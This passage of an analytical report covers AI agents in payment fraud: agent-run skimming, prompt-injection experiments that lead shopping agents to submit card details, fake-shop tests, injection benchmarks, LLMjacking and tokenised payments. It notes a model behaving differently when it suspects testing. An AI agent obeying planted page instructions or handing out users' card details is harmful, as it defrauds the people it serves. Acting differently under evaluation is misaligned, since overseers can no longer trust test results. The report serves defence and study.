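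Skimming was also thriving before July 2026. The *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* (2025) from Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company owned by Mastercard, says its researchers found more new skimmer infections in 2024 than ever before. Criminals posted 269 million stolen cards that year, for sale or for free. The next edition describes "industrial-scale support ecosystems" that allowed skimmers and card testing to flourish in 2025, so a criminal who couldn't write a skimmer could already buy help. Skimmers on some 119 websites are a serious crime, but they don't indicate a change in the overall trend.

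The two agent campaigns together took about 1.36 million cards, roughly 0.5% of the number that criminals posted in 2024. A single giveaway can be larger. In May 2026 an illegal card market announced that it was releasing 4.6 million records for free, according to SOCRadar's *B1ack’s Stash Releases 4.6 Million Stolen Credit Cards for Free* (2026), though such collections may include old and duplicate cards.

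One weakness of these comparisons is that the conventional figures include some thefts that used AI. Beller (2026), in *How payments fraud is growing in scale and sophistication*, an article for Mastercard about the 2025 findings, already describes criminals using AI to automate the theft of card details. It is also impossible to tell from a card on sale how the thief obtained it.

There is little evidence that agents have increased the total number of stolen cards. The stronger argument for their importance is that they do work that used to require skilled people. Conventional mass attacks tend to reuse one flaw against many identical systems, as the point-of-sale malware did. The shop campaign instead avoided the standard platforms and picked shops with their own code, which had to be studied one by one. Sela found that the agents' methods were mostly different from one victim to the next.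 Studying each shop this way used to take a skilled person's time, but in this campaign it cost about $25 a scan. At that price, smaller and more unusual shops become worth attacking, including some that had been safe mainly because they weren't worth the effort.

Sela goes further and says the agents achieved "far greater results, far faster" than most human attackers would have. That may be true, but Gambit had no comparable human campaign to measure against. Many of the flaws the agents found in both campaigns were also basic enough for an ordinary scanner or a moderately skilled person to find. A fair test would give people and agents the same targets and compare how many each breached and at what cost, which isn't possible with data from criminals' servers.

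The sample is also skewed, because Gambit and SOCRadar learned of these operations when each operator left a server accessible to researchers. More careful operators may be running similar campaigns undetected, and their methods could be better or different.

Both companies sell protection against attacks like these, which gives them a reason to emphasise the role of AI. In its report, Gambit urges organisations to adopt security that "matches the AI speed". This incentive probably affects the framing more than the card counts, since banks can check the stolen numbers against their own records. But neither company has named the victims, and Constantin notes that her publication, The Next Web, hadn't verified Gambit's findings.

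Fagerland's campaign has had the best outside check so far. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) reports that Reuters independently reviewed the hacker's activity on Cairn and identified several targets that NorForge hadn't named. Two of them, the farm-equipment maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja, acknowledged an incident. Deere said it had no indication that the intruder had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support pages. The victims have therefore partly confirmed the break-ins, but nobody has confirmed that this operator stole any cards. The operator's short Chinese instructions and interest in online shops resemble those in Gambit's report, so both counts may include some of the same companies.

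## Agents that give away their users' card details

Agents working for a thief stole card details from the retailers and payment processors. A cardholder's own agent can also give card details away by typing them into the wrong form.

### Why a shopping agent is exposed

An agent that buys things on the open web must have the user's card details, read pages written by strangers, and send data out. Kim and colleagues treat these as separate design choices, and a designer can reduce the risk by removing any one of them. A price-comparison agent without a card can still be deceived, but it has no card details to give away. An agent that reorders printer ink through one supplier's API reads very little that a stranger could have written. But an agent asked to find and buy the cheapest pair of running shoes needs all three capabilities.

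Anthropic points out, in describing its browser defences, that any web page, embedded document, advertisement or script can carry instructions meant for the agent. Browser agents can also fill in forms and click buttons, so a thief could use such instructions to make them submit a user's card details.

### From a planted post to a completed form

In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) set up every step of an attack that leads from a search to a stolen card. They invented a luxury refrigerator and built a website for it, with specifications, a privacy notice and a form that asked for card details in exchange for technical documents. Then they posted about the refrigerator on Reddit. Their main target was Anthropic's Computer Use, an early agent that operated a computer through its screen. They had put a card number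 and an address in its instructions.

The attack starts when a user asks the agent about the product. The agent searches the web, opens the Reddit post and finds an instruction to complete the request on the linked site. On that site it finds a second instruction, to fill in the form, and it submits the user's card details. Moderators are less likely to remove the post because the second instruction isn't on Reddit.

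The agent gave away the card details in all ten trials that began with the Reddit post. In ten more trials, the researchers gave it the link to the malicious site directly, and it never did. They conclude that agents trust well-known platforms too much. That's plausible, but using the direct link removed both the post's instruction and Reddit's reputation, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Ten trials is also a small sample. An agent that leaked the card a quarter of the time would have about a 1 in 18 chance of never leaking it in ten trials.

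The crudest posts, which had no pictures and gave hardly any reason to visit the site, worked best. The researchers chose an obscure product so that real shoppers' agents wouldn't come across it, so the trials measure what an agent does after finding such a post, not how often it would find one.

### Fraud that needs no hidden instructions

A fake shop can fool an agent just as it can fool a person. In August 2025 Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes a test in which its researchers opened the shop in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs the agent put the watch in the cart and filled in the saved address and card details without asking. In others it refused, or asked the user to complete the checkout. Guardio doesn't say how many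 runs ended each way, so the test shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

The test also began with the user already on the fake site, as if an advertisement had led them there, so the agent failed to catch a mistake the user had already made. Guardio didn't measure the share of people who would have paid at the same shop, which would be a fair comparison.

In another of its tests, the agent opened a fake Wells Fargo email, followed the link to a real phishing page and helped the user log in. The user never saw the sender's address, which was the best clue that the email was fake. An agent can make its user easier to fool even when the user types in the password.

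Fake shops are especially hard to detect with filters that search pages for planted instructions, because a fake shop needs to contain only what a real one would.

### Copies in logs, screenshots and memory

Card details can also leak when nobody is trying to deceive the agent. Kim and colleagues list logs and tool outputs among the places where agents expose personal data. Screenshots can expose it too. An agent that works by sight takes a new screenshot after each step, so the one taken after it fills in a payment form may show the card number. The harness then sends that screenshot to the AI company and may keep a copy. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) lists screenshots, page contents and cookies among the data that browsing agents take in or store.

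Some agents also have a long-term memory. Li and colleagues warn that card details given to MultiOn, another commercial agent, could stay in its memory long after a purchase, and users had no way to inspect them there. Each of these copies is one more place to steal the number from, although none goes directly to a thief. A prompt injection weeks later could still reach a card in the agent's memory.

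### Tests of Google's payment protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digital signatures to prove that a user authorised a purchase. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent using AP2 and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model, then asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six trials, the choice plainly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a brand. The signatures remained valid because they protect the order only after the agent has put it together.

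That attack changes what the user buys and doesn't expose the card. The researchers' second attack did expose private data, but the attacker was a customer of the same service who typed requests for other people's details. It succeeded in two of ten trials and partly succeeded in three more. This is closer to a conventional access-control flaw than to a deceptive web page. The credentials database could have been set to return only the logged-in customer's records, whatever query the model sent. Debi and colleagues likewise recommend putting such checks outside the model.

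The protocol has since changed. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) analysed the version released in April 2026, which also lets agents buy while the user is away. They found 48 threats, eight of them high-risk in at least one type of installation, and reached the same conclusion about signatures. They had to build their own test system because no complete public installation existed.

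### How late-2026 models perform

The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones resist prompt injection much better. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a similar test by Anthropic in September, an attacker with 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in only two of them. For comparison, 78.6% and 57.1% equal 11 and 8 out of 14.

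The September results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the tests the company ran before releasing the model. They vary a great deal with the setting and the attacker:

| Setting | Attacks | Success per attempt, no injection safeguards | Success per attempt, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Fixed set, first developed against an older model | 2.64% | 0% |
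| Graphical interface, 14 scenarios | Refined against the test scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Refined against the test scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | The same, with longer and more varied training | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The browser test is the closest to shopping, and its 0% result is encouraging. But it used a fixed set of attacks, and thieves can change theirs when they stop working. In the coding tests, a better-trained attacker raised the success rate against the same model from 9% to 57%, which suggests how much adapting could matter. Those attackers trained on the same scenarios used in the test, though, an advantage real thieves usually lack.

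Many of the successful attacks never reached Fable 5.1. When one of Anthropic's other safety filters blocks a request, for instance because it looks like hacking, an older model answers instead. Older models were answering in 21 of the 29 successful browser attacks and in every successful attack by the stronger coding attacker. A company that tests only its newest model could therefore overestimate its agent's safety.

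Gray Swan, a security firm, tested models from Anthropic and other companies on 37 scenarios, including attempts to steal private data and trigger unintended payments. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash and between 24% and 53% against most of the other companies' models. Anthropic, which has an interest in the results, published these figures and left out models that Gray Swan's earlier hacking competitions had targeted. Still, the gap is so wide that the choice of model probably makes a large difference to an agent's users.

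These scores go out of date quickly. In July, Claude Opus 5's rate on the same benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September, the results included newer attacks and scenarios from Gray Swan, and Opus 5's rate was 4.8%.

OpenAI's models show a similar trend, though less detail is available. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed instructions directly, but failed more often when the instructions came through tools and outside content, as they would for a shopping agent. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust.

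Anthropic's tests measure how often an agent follows a planted instruction, so an agent that paid at Guardio's fake Walmart wouldn't count as a failure. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

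### Small failure rates and a million agents

As an illustration, suppose that one million agents each meet a deceptive page and 0.5% of them give away a card:

1,000,000 × 0.005 = 5,000 cards

Targeting many agents costs a thief little more than targeting one, because the thief can use the same page for all of them. Anthropic makes the same point about email, where one malicious message sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises those inboxes.

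Five thousand cards is less than 1% of the number taken from the three payment processors in November. But a card that an agent uses for shopping is probably active, and the agent may also supply its CVV, which was missing for most of the processors' cards. The illustration's weakest assumption is that a million agents reach the page; if only a thousand do, the thief gets five cards.

Current tests can't rule out the 0.5% rate, although it isn't a measured figure. If one in 200 deceptive pages could fool an agent, a test with 110 deceptive pages would more likely than not contain no pages that fool it, and the agent's measured failure rate would be 0%.

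The number of cards a thief gets from one page also depends on whether agents fail independently. If each of a million agents had its own 0.5% chance of being fooled, the thief would almost always get between 4,800 and 5,200 cards. At the other extreme, if all the agents were built on the same model, one page in 200 might fool every agent and yield a million cards, while the other 199 yielded none. The average would be 5,000 cards per page in both cases.

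The browser test ran each of 110 scenarios ten times. Without safeguards, Fable 5.1 failed 29 times, all in 10 of the scenarios. If every scenario had been equally dangerous, the failures would have been spread over about 26 of them. The content of the page therefore matters a good deal, although even in those ten scenarios the agent failed less than a third of the time.

Guardio warns that thieves can use the same models their victims use and revise a scam until it works. A failure rate averaged over many pages then understates the danger from the page a thief finally publishes. But a page that fools thousands of agents at once is easier to notice than thousands of separate scams, and an AI company can block it for all its users.

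### Separating instructions from data

Prompt injection works because a model can't always tell the user's instructions from the contents of a web page. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to set untrusted text apart, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Anthropic's strongest protection, auto mode, checks incoming text for planted instructions, then checks the model's actions before they take effect.

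Auto mode was on for the 0% result in the browser test. Fable 5, the previous model, failed once in 1,100 attempts with auto mode and about 66 times without it. Checking incoming text doesn't help against a fake shop that contains no instructions, but the check on actions might stop the payment if it can recognise the shop as fake. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, which is a good reason to add protections that still work after the model has been fooled.

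### Asking the user before payment

Users can stop a bad payment only if the browser asks them to confirm it at the right time. Li's form required card details in exchange for documents, so the agent made no purchase, and a browser that asked for confirmation only before purchases would not have alerted the user. Asking whenever card details are about to leave the browser is safer.

The user also needs accurate information about the purchase. If a deceived agent writes the approval request, it may describe the fake shop as Walmart. AP2 therefore shows the purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. For a web purchase, such a screen should show the site's real address and the amount.

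Frequent approval requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop reading new ones. In the illustration above, users would lose all 5,000 cards if they approved everything, and 500 if they caught nine bad requests in ten.

The evidence that confirmations annoy people is stronger than the evidence that they protect them. In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 users of such agents. They list excessive confirmations among the things that disrupt people's work, alongside losses from mistaken purchases. Asking for fewer confirmations would probably lead to more mistaken purchases. The study is qualitative, so it can't measure how much time people lose to confirmations or how often they approve them without reading.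 Most interviewees worked or studied in technical fields and may be more patient with an awkward tool than other shoppers.

### Restricting sites and hiding the card number

A browser can refuse to open sites on a list of known scams, but it takes time to add new ones. Google Safe Browsing was active in Comet but flagged neither Guardio's new shop nor the Wells Fargo page, which had been online for several days.

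A list of permitted sites is stricter. It would have stopped Li's attack even with Reddit on the list, because the form was on a site that nobody had approved. But it also prevents the agent from buying from a shop the user hasn't used before, which is often the reason for sending an agent to search. The check on which sites the agent may visit can also be bypassed, as Mudryi and colleagues found in Browser Use, a popular open-source agent.

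Browser Use also introduced a way to keep card numbers from the model. The user's computer stores the number under a name such as "card_number", and the model receives only the name. When the model types "card_number" into a form, software on the computer replaces it with the digits. The AI company never receives the number in the prompt, which removes one source of leaks, though a later screenshot of the form could still reveal it. Mudryi and colleagues add that the model may use the wrong name and so send data the user never meant to share.

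Hiding the card number from an agent doesn't stop a deceived agent from using it. In Guardio's test, the card details came from the browser's autofill store and still ended up in the fake shop's form. The software that fills in the number also has to check which site will receive it. Browsers already do this for passwords, which they normally offer only on the site where the user saved them. A saved card is meant to work at any shop, so the browser has no saved site to compare with the current one. It could treat a card as approved only at shops where the user has paid before, and ask the user at each new shop, where they have the most reason to read the question.

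## How stolen cards and API keys become money and more AI access

A thief who steals card numbers has to find out which cards work and turn them into money before the banks react. A stolen API key is quicker to exploit because the thief can use it to run AI models immediately or sell the access.

### Sorting and testing the cards

Thieves first sort the stolen card records, because one with a CVV, a future expiry date and the cardholder's name is worth more than a bare number. Contact details also add value. Recorded Future found that 82% of the records stolen from online purchases and offered for sale in 2025 included an email address or phone number, up from 73% a year earlier. Thieves use these details to trick cardholders into revealing the one-time password that a bank sends to approve a purchase or add a card to a phone's digital wallet. Shops and banks tend to trust payments from a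 wallet.

Many thieves sell the cards instead of using them. Recorded Future counted more than 142 million records for sale on illegal markets in 2025, 19% fewer than in 2024. It attributes the fall partly to police action, which closed a large market called BidenCash. But criminals also gave away about 142 million records, 26% more than the year before, so the total hardly changed. Several groups may share the income from one theft. The operators of AcceptCar, a skimming service, install and run the skimmer for their customers and take half the proceeds from card sales or 70% of the raw data.

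Sellers test cards to show they work, and buyers often test them again. Testing services do this by making tiny payments through the merchant accounts of legitimate shops. Recorded Future identified more than 1,350 merchant accounts that testers used in 2025. It had never seen 94% of them before, which suggests testers move on as banks learn to recognise the old ones.

According to the same report, services on the messaging app Telegram helped validate at least 27 million card records that year. The report also describes these as records exposed during validation attempts, so the count could include cards that failed. Some of the services also generate card numbers by starting with a bank's opening digits and trying combinations until one is accepted. A number found this way can belong to a real customer even though nobody stole it from a shop.

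### An AI browser with eleven cards

Kaiserman, Kaye and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Signs of AI-Agent Abuse*, describe what may be card testing by an agent. They work for HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots. Over two days, an agent they identified as Perplexity's Comet browser tried to add eleven credit cards to one account at a retailer. It attempted six payments. The first five failed, including one with the account's saved card and one with its loyalty points, but the sixth, also with loyalty points, succeeded.

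Kaiserman and colleagues call the case only "potential carding abuse" and don't report that any of the eleven cards was stolen, though eleven is a lot for an honest shopper. If it was card testing, it was slow compared with the Telegram services, which handled an average of about 74,000 records a day. A simple script can also submit card numbers more cheaply than an agent can. An agent would be more useful inside a hijacked account, where it could try one payment method after another much as a customer would.

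### Who pays at each stage

Once a card passes its test, the thief or someone who bought the card typically orders something easy to resell, such as gift cards or electronics. The shop and the issuing bank screen the payment for signs of fraud. If they approve it and the cardholder later disputes it, the bank refunds the cardholder and can usually take the money back from the shop through a forced reversal called a chargeback. The shop then loses both the goods and the money. If the bank verified the shopper's identity during checkout, the bank usually bears the loss instead.

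| Stage | What happens | Who usually bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | The breached company investigates and repairs its systems | The breached company |
| Card testing | A shop's account handles many tiny payments | The shop, in fees and staff time |
| Resale | A criminal buys cards, some of which no longer work | The criminal buyer |
| Fraud screening | Banks and shops block suspicious payments | Banks and shops, and honest customers whose payments they refuse |
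| Purchase and dispute | The bank refunds the cardholder and may reclaim the money | The shop, or the bank if it verified the buyer |
| Replacement | The bank cancels the card and sends a new one | The bank, and the cardholder in time |

The rules vary by country and card network. Cardholders who report fraud promptly generally get their money back, but those who overlook a small charge pay for it themselves.

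Shopping agents will probably make disputes more expensive. Recorded Future says a bank may have to work out whether a thief used the card, the customer's agent misbehaved, or the customer is falsely denying a purchase. The bank pays for that investigation even when someone else covers the loss.

### Why a stolen card may cause no loss

Most stolen cards have to get past several obstacles before they cause a loss. Suppose thieves take 100,000 unexpired cards and the banks replace 75,000 before anyone uses them. The thieves try one $200 purchase with each of the remaining 25,000, and fraud screening blocks 80% of these. The loss is:

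25,000 × 0.20 × $200 = $1 million

That is $10 per stolen card. If each replacement costs $5, the banks also spend $375,000 on new cards to prevent fraud.

These figures are illustrative, but the 75% matches a claim in Recorded Future's *The Fraud Ecosystem Has Industrialized* that 75% of compromised cards are identified before fraud occurs. Recorded Future sells the service that identifies them, and a bank may know a card is stolen without cancelling it.

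Neither Gambit nor SOCRadar measured losses from the two card thefts of autumn 2026. The issuing banks are better placed to do so, but they would need to compare fraud on the stolen cards with fraud on similar cards that weren't stolen, because some of the stolen cards would have been used fraudulently anyway.

### Australian cards at overseas shops

Fraud screening works much better in some places than in others. AusPayNet, the Australian payments industry's self-regulatory body, told iTnews that overseas online payments with Australian cards have about 15 times the fraud rate of domestic ones. These overseas payments make up about 4% of spending on the cards but more than half of the fraud.

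Toby Evans, AusPayNet's head of economic crime, attributes the difference to the industry's authentication requirements for online payments, which apply to Australian shops and their banks but not to overseas shops. This is plausible, though the figures can't show how much of the gap it explains. Overseas shops may also sell more of the goods that thieves want, and some may be fraudulent themselves.

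The difference matters because thieves can choose where to use a card. In the example above, if they found shops that blocked only 40% of their purchases, the loss would rise from $1 million to $3 million. Of the Australian cards in the November theft, 46,955 had a future expiry date and 39,093 came with a CVV. Strict checks at Australian shops do little to protect those cardholders if a thief can buy from a shop abroad with weaker checks.

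### The $82,314 Gemini bill

The owner of a stolen API key can't ask an issuing bank for a refund. In February 2026, three developers in Mexico who usually spent about $180 a month on Google's Gemini models received a bill for $82,314.44. Someone had used their key to generate text and images for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. At the average rate of about $1,700 an hour, a $1,000 spending cap would have stopped the thief after about 35 minutes.

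The developers deleted the exposed keys, switched off Gemini and filed a complaint with the FBI. According to Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, a Google representative cited the company's "Shared Responsibility Model", under which customers must secure their own credentials. Google had not offered to reduce the bill at that point, and no later settlement is known. The developers feared that paying even a third of the bill could bankrupt them. Most of these details come from one developer's posts on Reddit, where people disagreed about whether the team had left the key in a public place.

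Posts on Google's developer forum describe similar disputes. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a user with a $6,909 bill quotes Google's support staff as saying that unintended use generally counts as "valid usage" unless Google's own error caused it. The thief sent more than a billion requests, and the API refused 99% of them with rate-limit error 429. Without the rate limit, the bill would have been almost $700,000, assuming every request succeeded at the same average price.

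Another user, in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, reports a $14,000 bill at a family tyre shop in Brazil. The user blames a key that wasn't restricted to specific services, and says Gemini was enabled without warning. If that is right, a key that its owner considers harmless can later become a payment credential.

### The trade in stolen AI access

Security companies call the theft of access to paid AI models "LLMjacking". Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) summarises a November report by Google's threat researchers. They found that one group of criminals breaks into companies' cloud accounts, while another runs "LLM mixers", which pool the stolen access and resell it.

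A mixer called Jet Night sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. One of its suppliers used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night would need almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to earn that much, so the criminals probably made a small fraction of what the victim lost.

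Thieves test stolen API keys much as they test stolen cards. One group collected keys from public GitHub repositories and tried them with requests too small to trigger the owners' security alerts. In several cases, attackers used stolen credentials to switch on AI services that were off, so leaving those services off doesn't necessarily protect a company. Another attacker kept creating and deleting accounts within a victim's cloud service to get around rate limits, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

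The security company CrowdStrike directly observed demand from resale customers in a May 2026 case. An intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider throttled them. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports that the requests varied in size and involved several models and regions, and that many appeared to come from customers whose traffic the intruder was routing through the account.

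In January, Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* described a marketplace, silver.inc, that sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. By September, some sellers were offering discounts of 70% to 90% (Kirk, 2026, *Inside the underground market for AI access*). Prices for AI accounts, as opposed to metered access, more than doubled on criminal forums during 2026, according to Google figures in Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). Company accounts sell much better than personal ones.

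A low price alone doesn't prove that access is stolen. Kirk, of the identity-management company Okta, describes a service called Poison Claude that hoards $100 promotional credits from Amazon's cloud division. It had nearly 900 active users. Google's researchers argue that Jet Night's prices are profitable only with stolen keys, but free credits could also explain them. The stolen keys that the researchers traced to Jet Night are better evidence.

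This trade also doesn't depend on AI agents. Kirk examined data that malware had copied from 5,871 infected computers and found dozens of working API keys and thousands of valid session tokens. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies one may not need a password.

### A possible loop from theft to AI access

Criminals could use stolen cards and API keys to run agents that steal more of both. There is evidence for most parts of this loop, but no public case shows the whole loop.

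| Link | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves test stolen cards | Recorded Future's records of testing services | Documented at large scale |
| Thieves buy AI access with tested cards | One attempted purchase, which Anthropic blocked | Attempt documented, success inferred |
| Thieves use or resell access from stolen keys | Investigations by Google and CrowdStrike | Documented |
| Criminals run agents on stolen access | A case in Google's November report | Documented |
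| Those agents steal more cards or keys | Separate cases that each show part of the process | Inferred |

TechRadar reports that in the Google case, an intruder enabled agents in a victim's account and installed a program that used a language model to work out how to carry out instructions, then ran the resulting commands. This shows that criminals run agents at a victim's expense, but not that these agents stole anyone else's credentials.

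Two other cases come close to showing the final link. In the first, Sysdig, a cloud security company, found attackers using somebody else's AI model to power an automated attack tool. IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* reports that the attackers were still testing the tool and that Sysdig didn't see them use it on a third party. They didn't need a stolen key because the model was on a server open to anyone. In the second, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built a group of agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The agents used an AI coding chatbot, which the attacker may have paid for.

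Thieves can often afford to pay for AI access, as the AI costs of the autumn card thefts suggest. They may have a stronger reason to use stolen access if they want to hide, because, as Kirk points out, attacks from somebody else's account are harder for investigators to trace.

Whether the loop could grow depends on how many new keys the agents find before the owner revokes the old one. If a stolen key works for T hours and the agents running on it find g usable keys an hour, each key leads to R new ones:

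R = g × T

Suppose each stolen key works for eight hours. If agents using it find one new usable key every ten hours, R is 0.8, and 100 stolen keys fall to about 11 after ten rounds. If they find one every five hours, R is 1.6, and the 100 keys grow to about 11,000. No published study has measured R, and the calculation assumes that the agents never run out of poorly protected keys. Faster revocation lowers R. In the second case, halving the time a key works would cut R from 1.6 to 0.8, so the number of stolen keys would shrink instead of grow.

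### The attempted purchase from Anthropic

The evidence for the link from stolen cards to AI access comes from Recorded Future's *The $0 Transaction That Signaled a Nation-State Cyberattack*. The company followed one compromised card through a merchant account that a card-testing service was abusing:

| Date in 2025 | Event | Recorded Future's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September | First test | A check soon after the theft |
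| 10 October | Second test | A check that the card still worked, perhaps before its sale |
| 21 October | Two more tests | A buyer checking the card |
| 22 October | Attempted purchase of about $200 from Anthropic | An attempt to get access to its AI |

Anthropic detected and blocked the attempted purchase. The case is often dated to November because Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that month. An AI system had largely carried out the campaign, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Recorded Future suggests that the card is connected to the campaign, citing the timing and similarities in infrastructure and behaviour, but says it can't definitively link the two.

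The connection is weaker than the title implies. The testing service had English and Chinese interfaces and advertised in Chinese-language Telegram groups, so its customers probably included many ordinary criminals. Kirk notes that people in China can't use the leading American models directly, which gives buyers with no interest in espionage a reason to get access indirectly. The buyer may also have planned to resell the access. The sequence of tests is good evidence that somebody tried to pay for AI with a stolen card, but not of what they wanted the AI for.

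### Where shared signals could break the loop

The first test took place 24 days before the attempted purchase. If the issuing bank had known that testers were using that merchant account, it could have replaced the card or looked more closely at later payments. Recorded Future sells lists of such merchants. In 2025, 94% of them were new, so a list soon goes out of date, and banks and payment processors would need to quickly share what they find. They also can't block every merchant on a list. For example, testers have abused a US state court's payment system, and blocking it would stop people from paying the court.

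An AI company that blocks a suspicious payment could tell the issuing bank, which could cancel the card before the thief tries another shop. A bank could also report a disputed payment so the AI company can close the account and look for related ones. Recorded Future also recommends comparing the cardholder's details with those on the new account. A mismatch is only weak evidence of fraud, since people often pay for a relative or employee, but it is stronger evidence when the card has recently been run through a card-testing service.

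AI providers could also share signals with each other. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind one address. If only one provider closes a reseller's accounts, the reseller can send customers to the others. The group recommends that providers look for network data associated with such services, and a provider that identifies one could share the details with other providers. Honest companies use similar software to manage several AI suppliers, so using it isn't proof of theft.

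Sharing sign-up records could also help. At an AI video company, Kirk's team logged more than 105,000 attempts to create accounts in one month from 251 internet addresses, or more than 400 per address. Other providers could check for attempts from the same addresses. But many people may share an address, and thieves can relay their traffic through home internet connections. If every provider blocked an address because one had reported it, an innocent customer could lose access to several AI services at once, so providers would need to check a reported address's accounts before closing them.

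## Protecting payment credentials

Even when banks and AI companies share warnings, a thief may use a stolen credential before they can cancel it. They can avoid much of this risk by limiting in advance where a credential works, for how long, who can use it and how much they can spend. A plain card number has hardly any of these limits, so anyone who also knows the expiry date and CVV can try it at almost any online shop until the bank cancels it.

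### A tokenised payment, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes for no more than $80. The user has already typed a card number into a digital wallet, which exchanged it for a substitute number from the card network, called a network token. The network keeps the link between the two numbers in a secure database called a vault. Visa's token service follows a specification from EMVCo, a technical body owned by Visa, Mastercard and four other card networks.

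Once the agent has found the shoes, the AI company that runs it sends a payment processor the network token, the limits for this purchase and a cryptogram, a one-time code that helps show the token isn't a stolen copy. The processor returns a second token that carries the limits, and the AI company passes it to the shop. When the shop asks for payment, the processor checks the limits and forwards the network token and cryptogram to the card network. The network looks up the real card number and asks the issuing bank to approve the payment. Some systems use a single token instead of two.

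| Where the thief strikes | What the thief gets |
|---|---|
| The form where the user first enters the card | The full card number, expiry date and CVV |
| The network's vault | The real number behind every token |
| The AI company's stored cards | Network tokens, which are hard to use without a fresh cryptogram |
| The agent's context or the shop's checkout | A token for one purchase at one shop |
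| The shop's records after the sale | A used token, with a name and address that could help in a scam |

The real card number still exists in a few places, which may include the processor, and those places need the strongest protection. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed, the AI company can send the processor a full card number and security code instead of a network token. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* warns that companies that integrate with it directly will handle card data and may have to meet more of the card industry's security rules.

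### A token worth $80 for one hour

According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, each token must have a shop, a checkout session, a maximum amount and an expiry time. It works only once. Here is how a token for the running shoes compares with a card that has $5,000 of credit left:

| | Token | Full card number with CVV |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | One checkout at one shop | Almost any online shop |
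| For how long | One hour | Until the bank cancels it or it expires |
| How often | Once | Repeatedly |
| Most a thief can spend | $80 | $5,000 |

The difference is larger for a thief who copies a shop's old records. If the shop takes 1,000 of these payments a day and keeps the tokens for a year, the thief gets 365,000 tokens. Only about 42 of them are less than an hour old, and those are worth at most $3,360 in total, even if the agents haven't used any. If the shop had stored full card details instead, and each card led to the $10 loss in the earlier illustration, the total loss would be $3.65 million.

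The one-hour limit is less effective against an intruder who stays in the shop's systems and sees each token as it arrives. That intruder could try to use up to $80,000 worth of tokens a day, but only at that shop and only before each real purchase went through.

Tokens also limit the damage when an agent is fooled. If a fake shop deceives 5,000 agents and each hands over a token capped at $80, the shop can take no more than $400,000. With full card details, it could charge the same customers again or sell the details.

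### Google's signed mandates

A payment can be within its limit even if the user never agreed to it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with signed documents called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which shows the shop that the agent may place an order, and a payment mandate, which shows the wallet, card network and processor that it may pay. Each mandate contains a hash of the order, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone changes the order.

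A user who is present approves the finished order on the trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls. A user who will be away signs "open" mandates in advance that set conditions for the purchase. These mandates name the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the matching private key. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs "closed" mandates for that order, and conventional software at the shop and the wallet checks them against the user's conditions.

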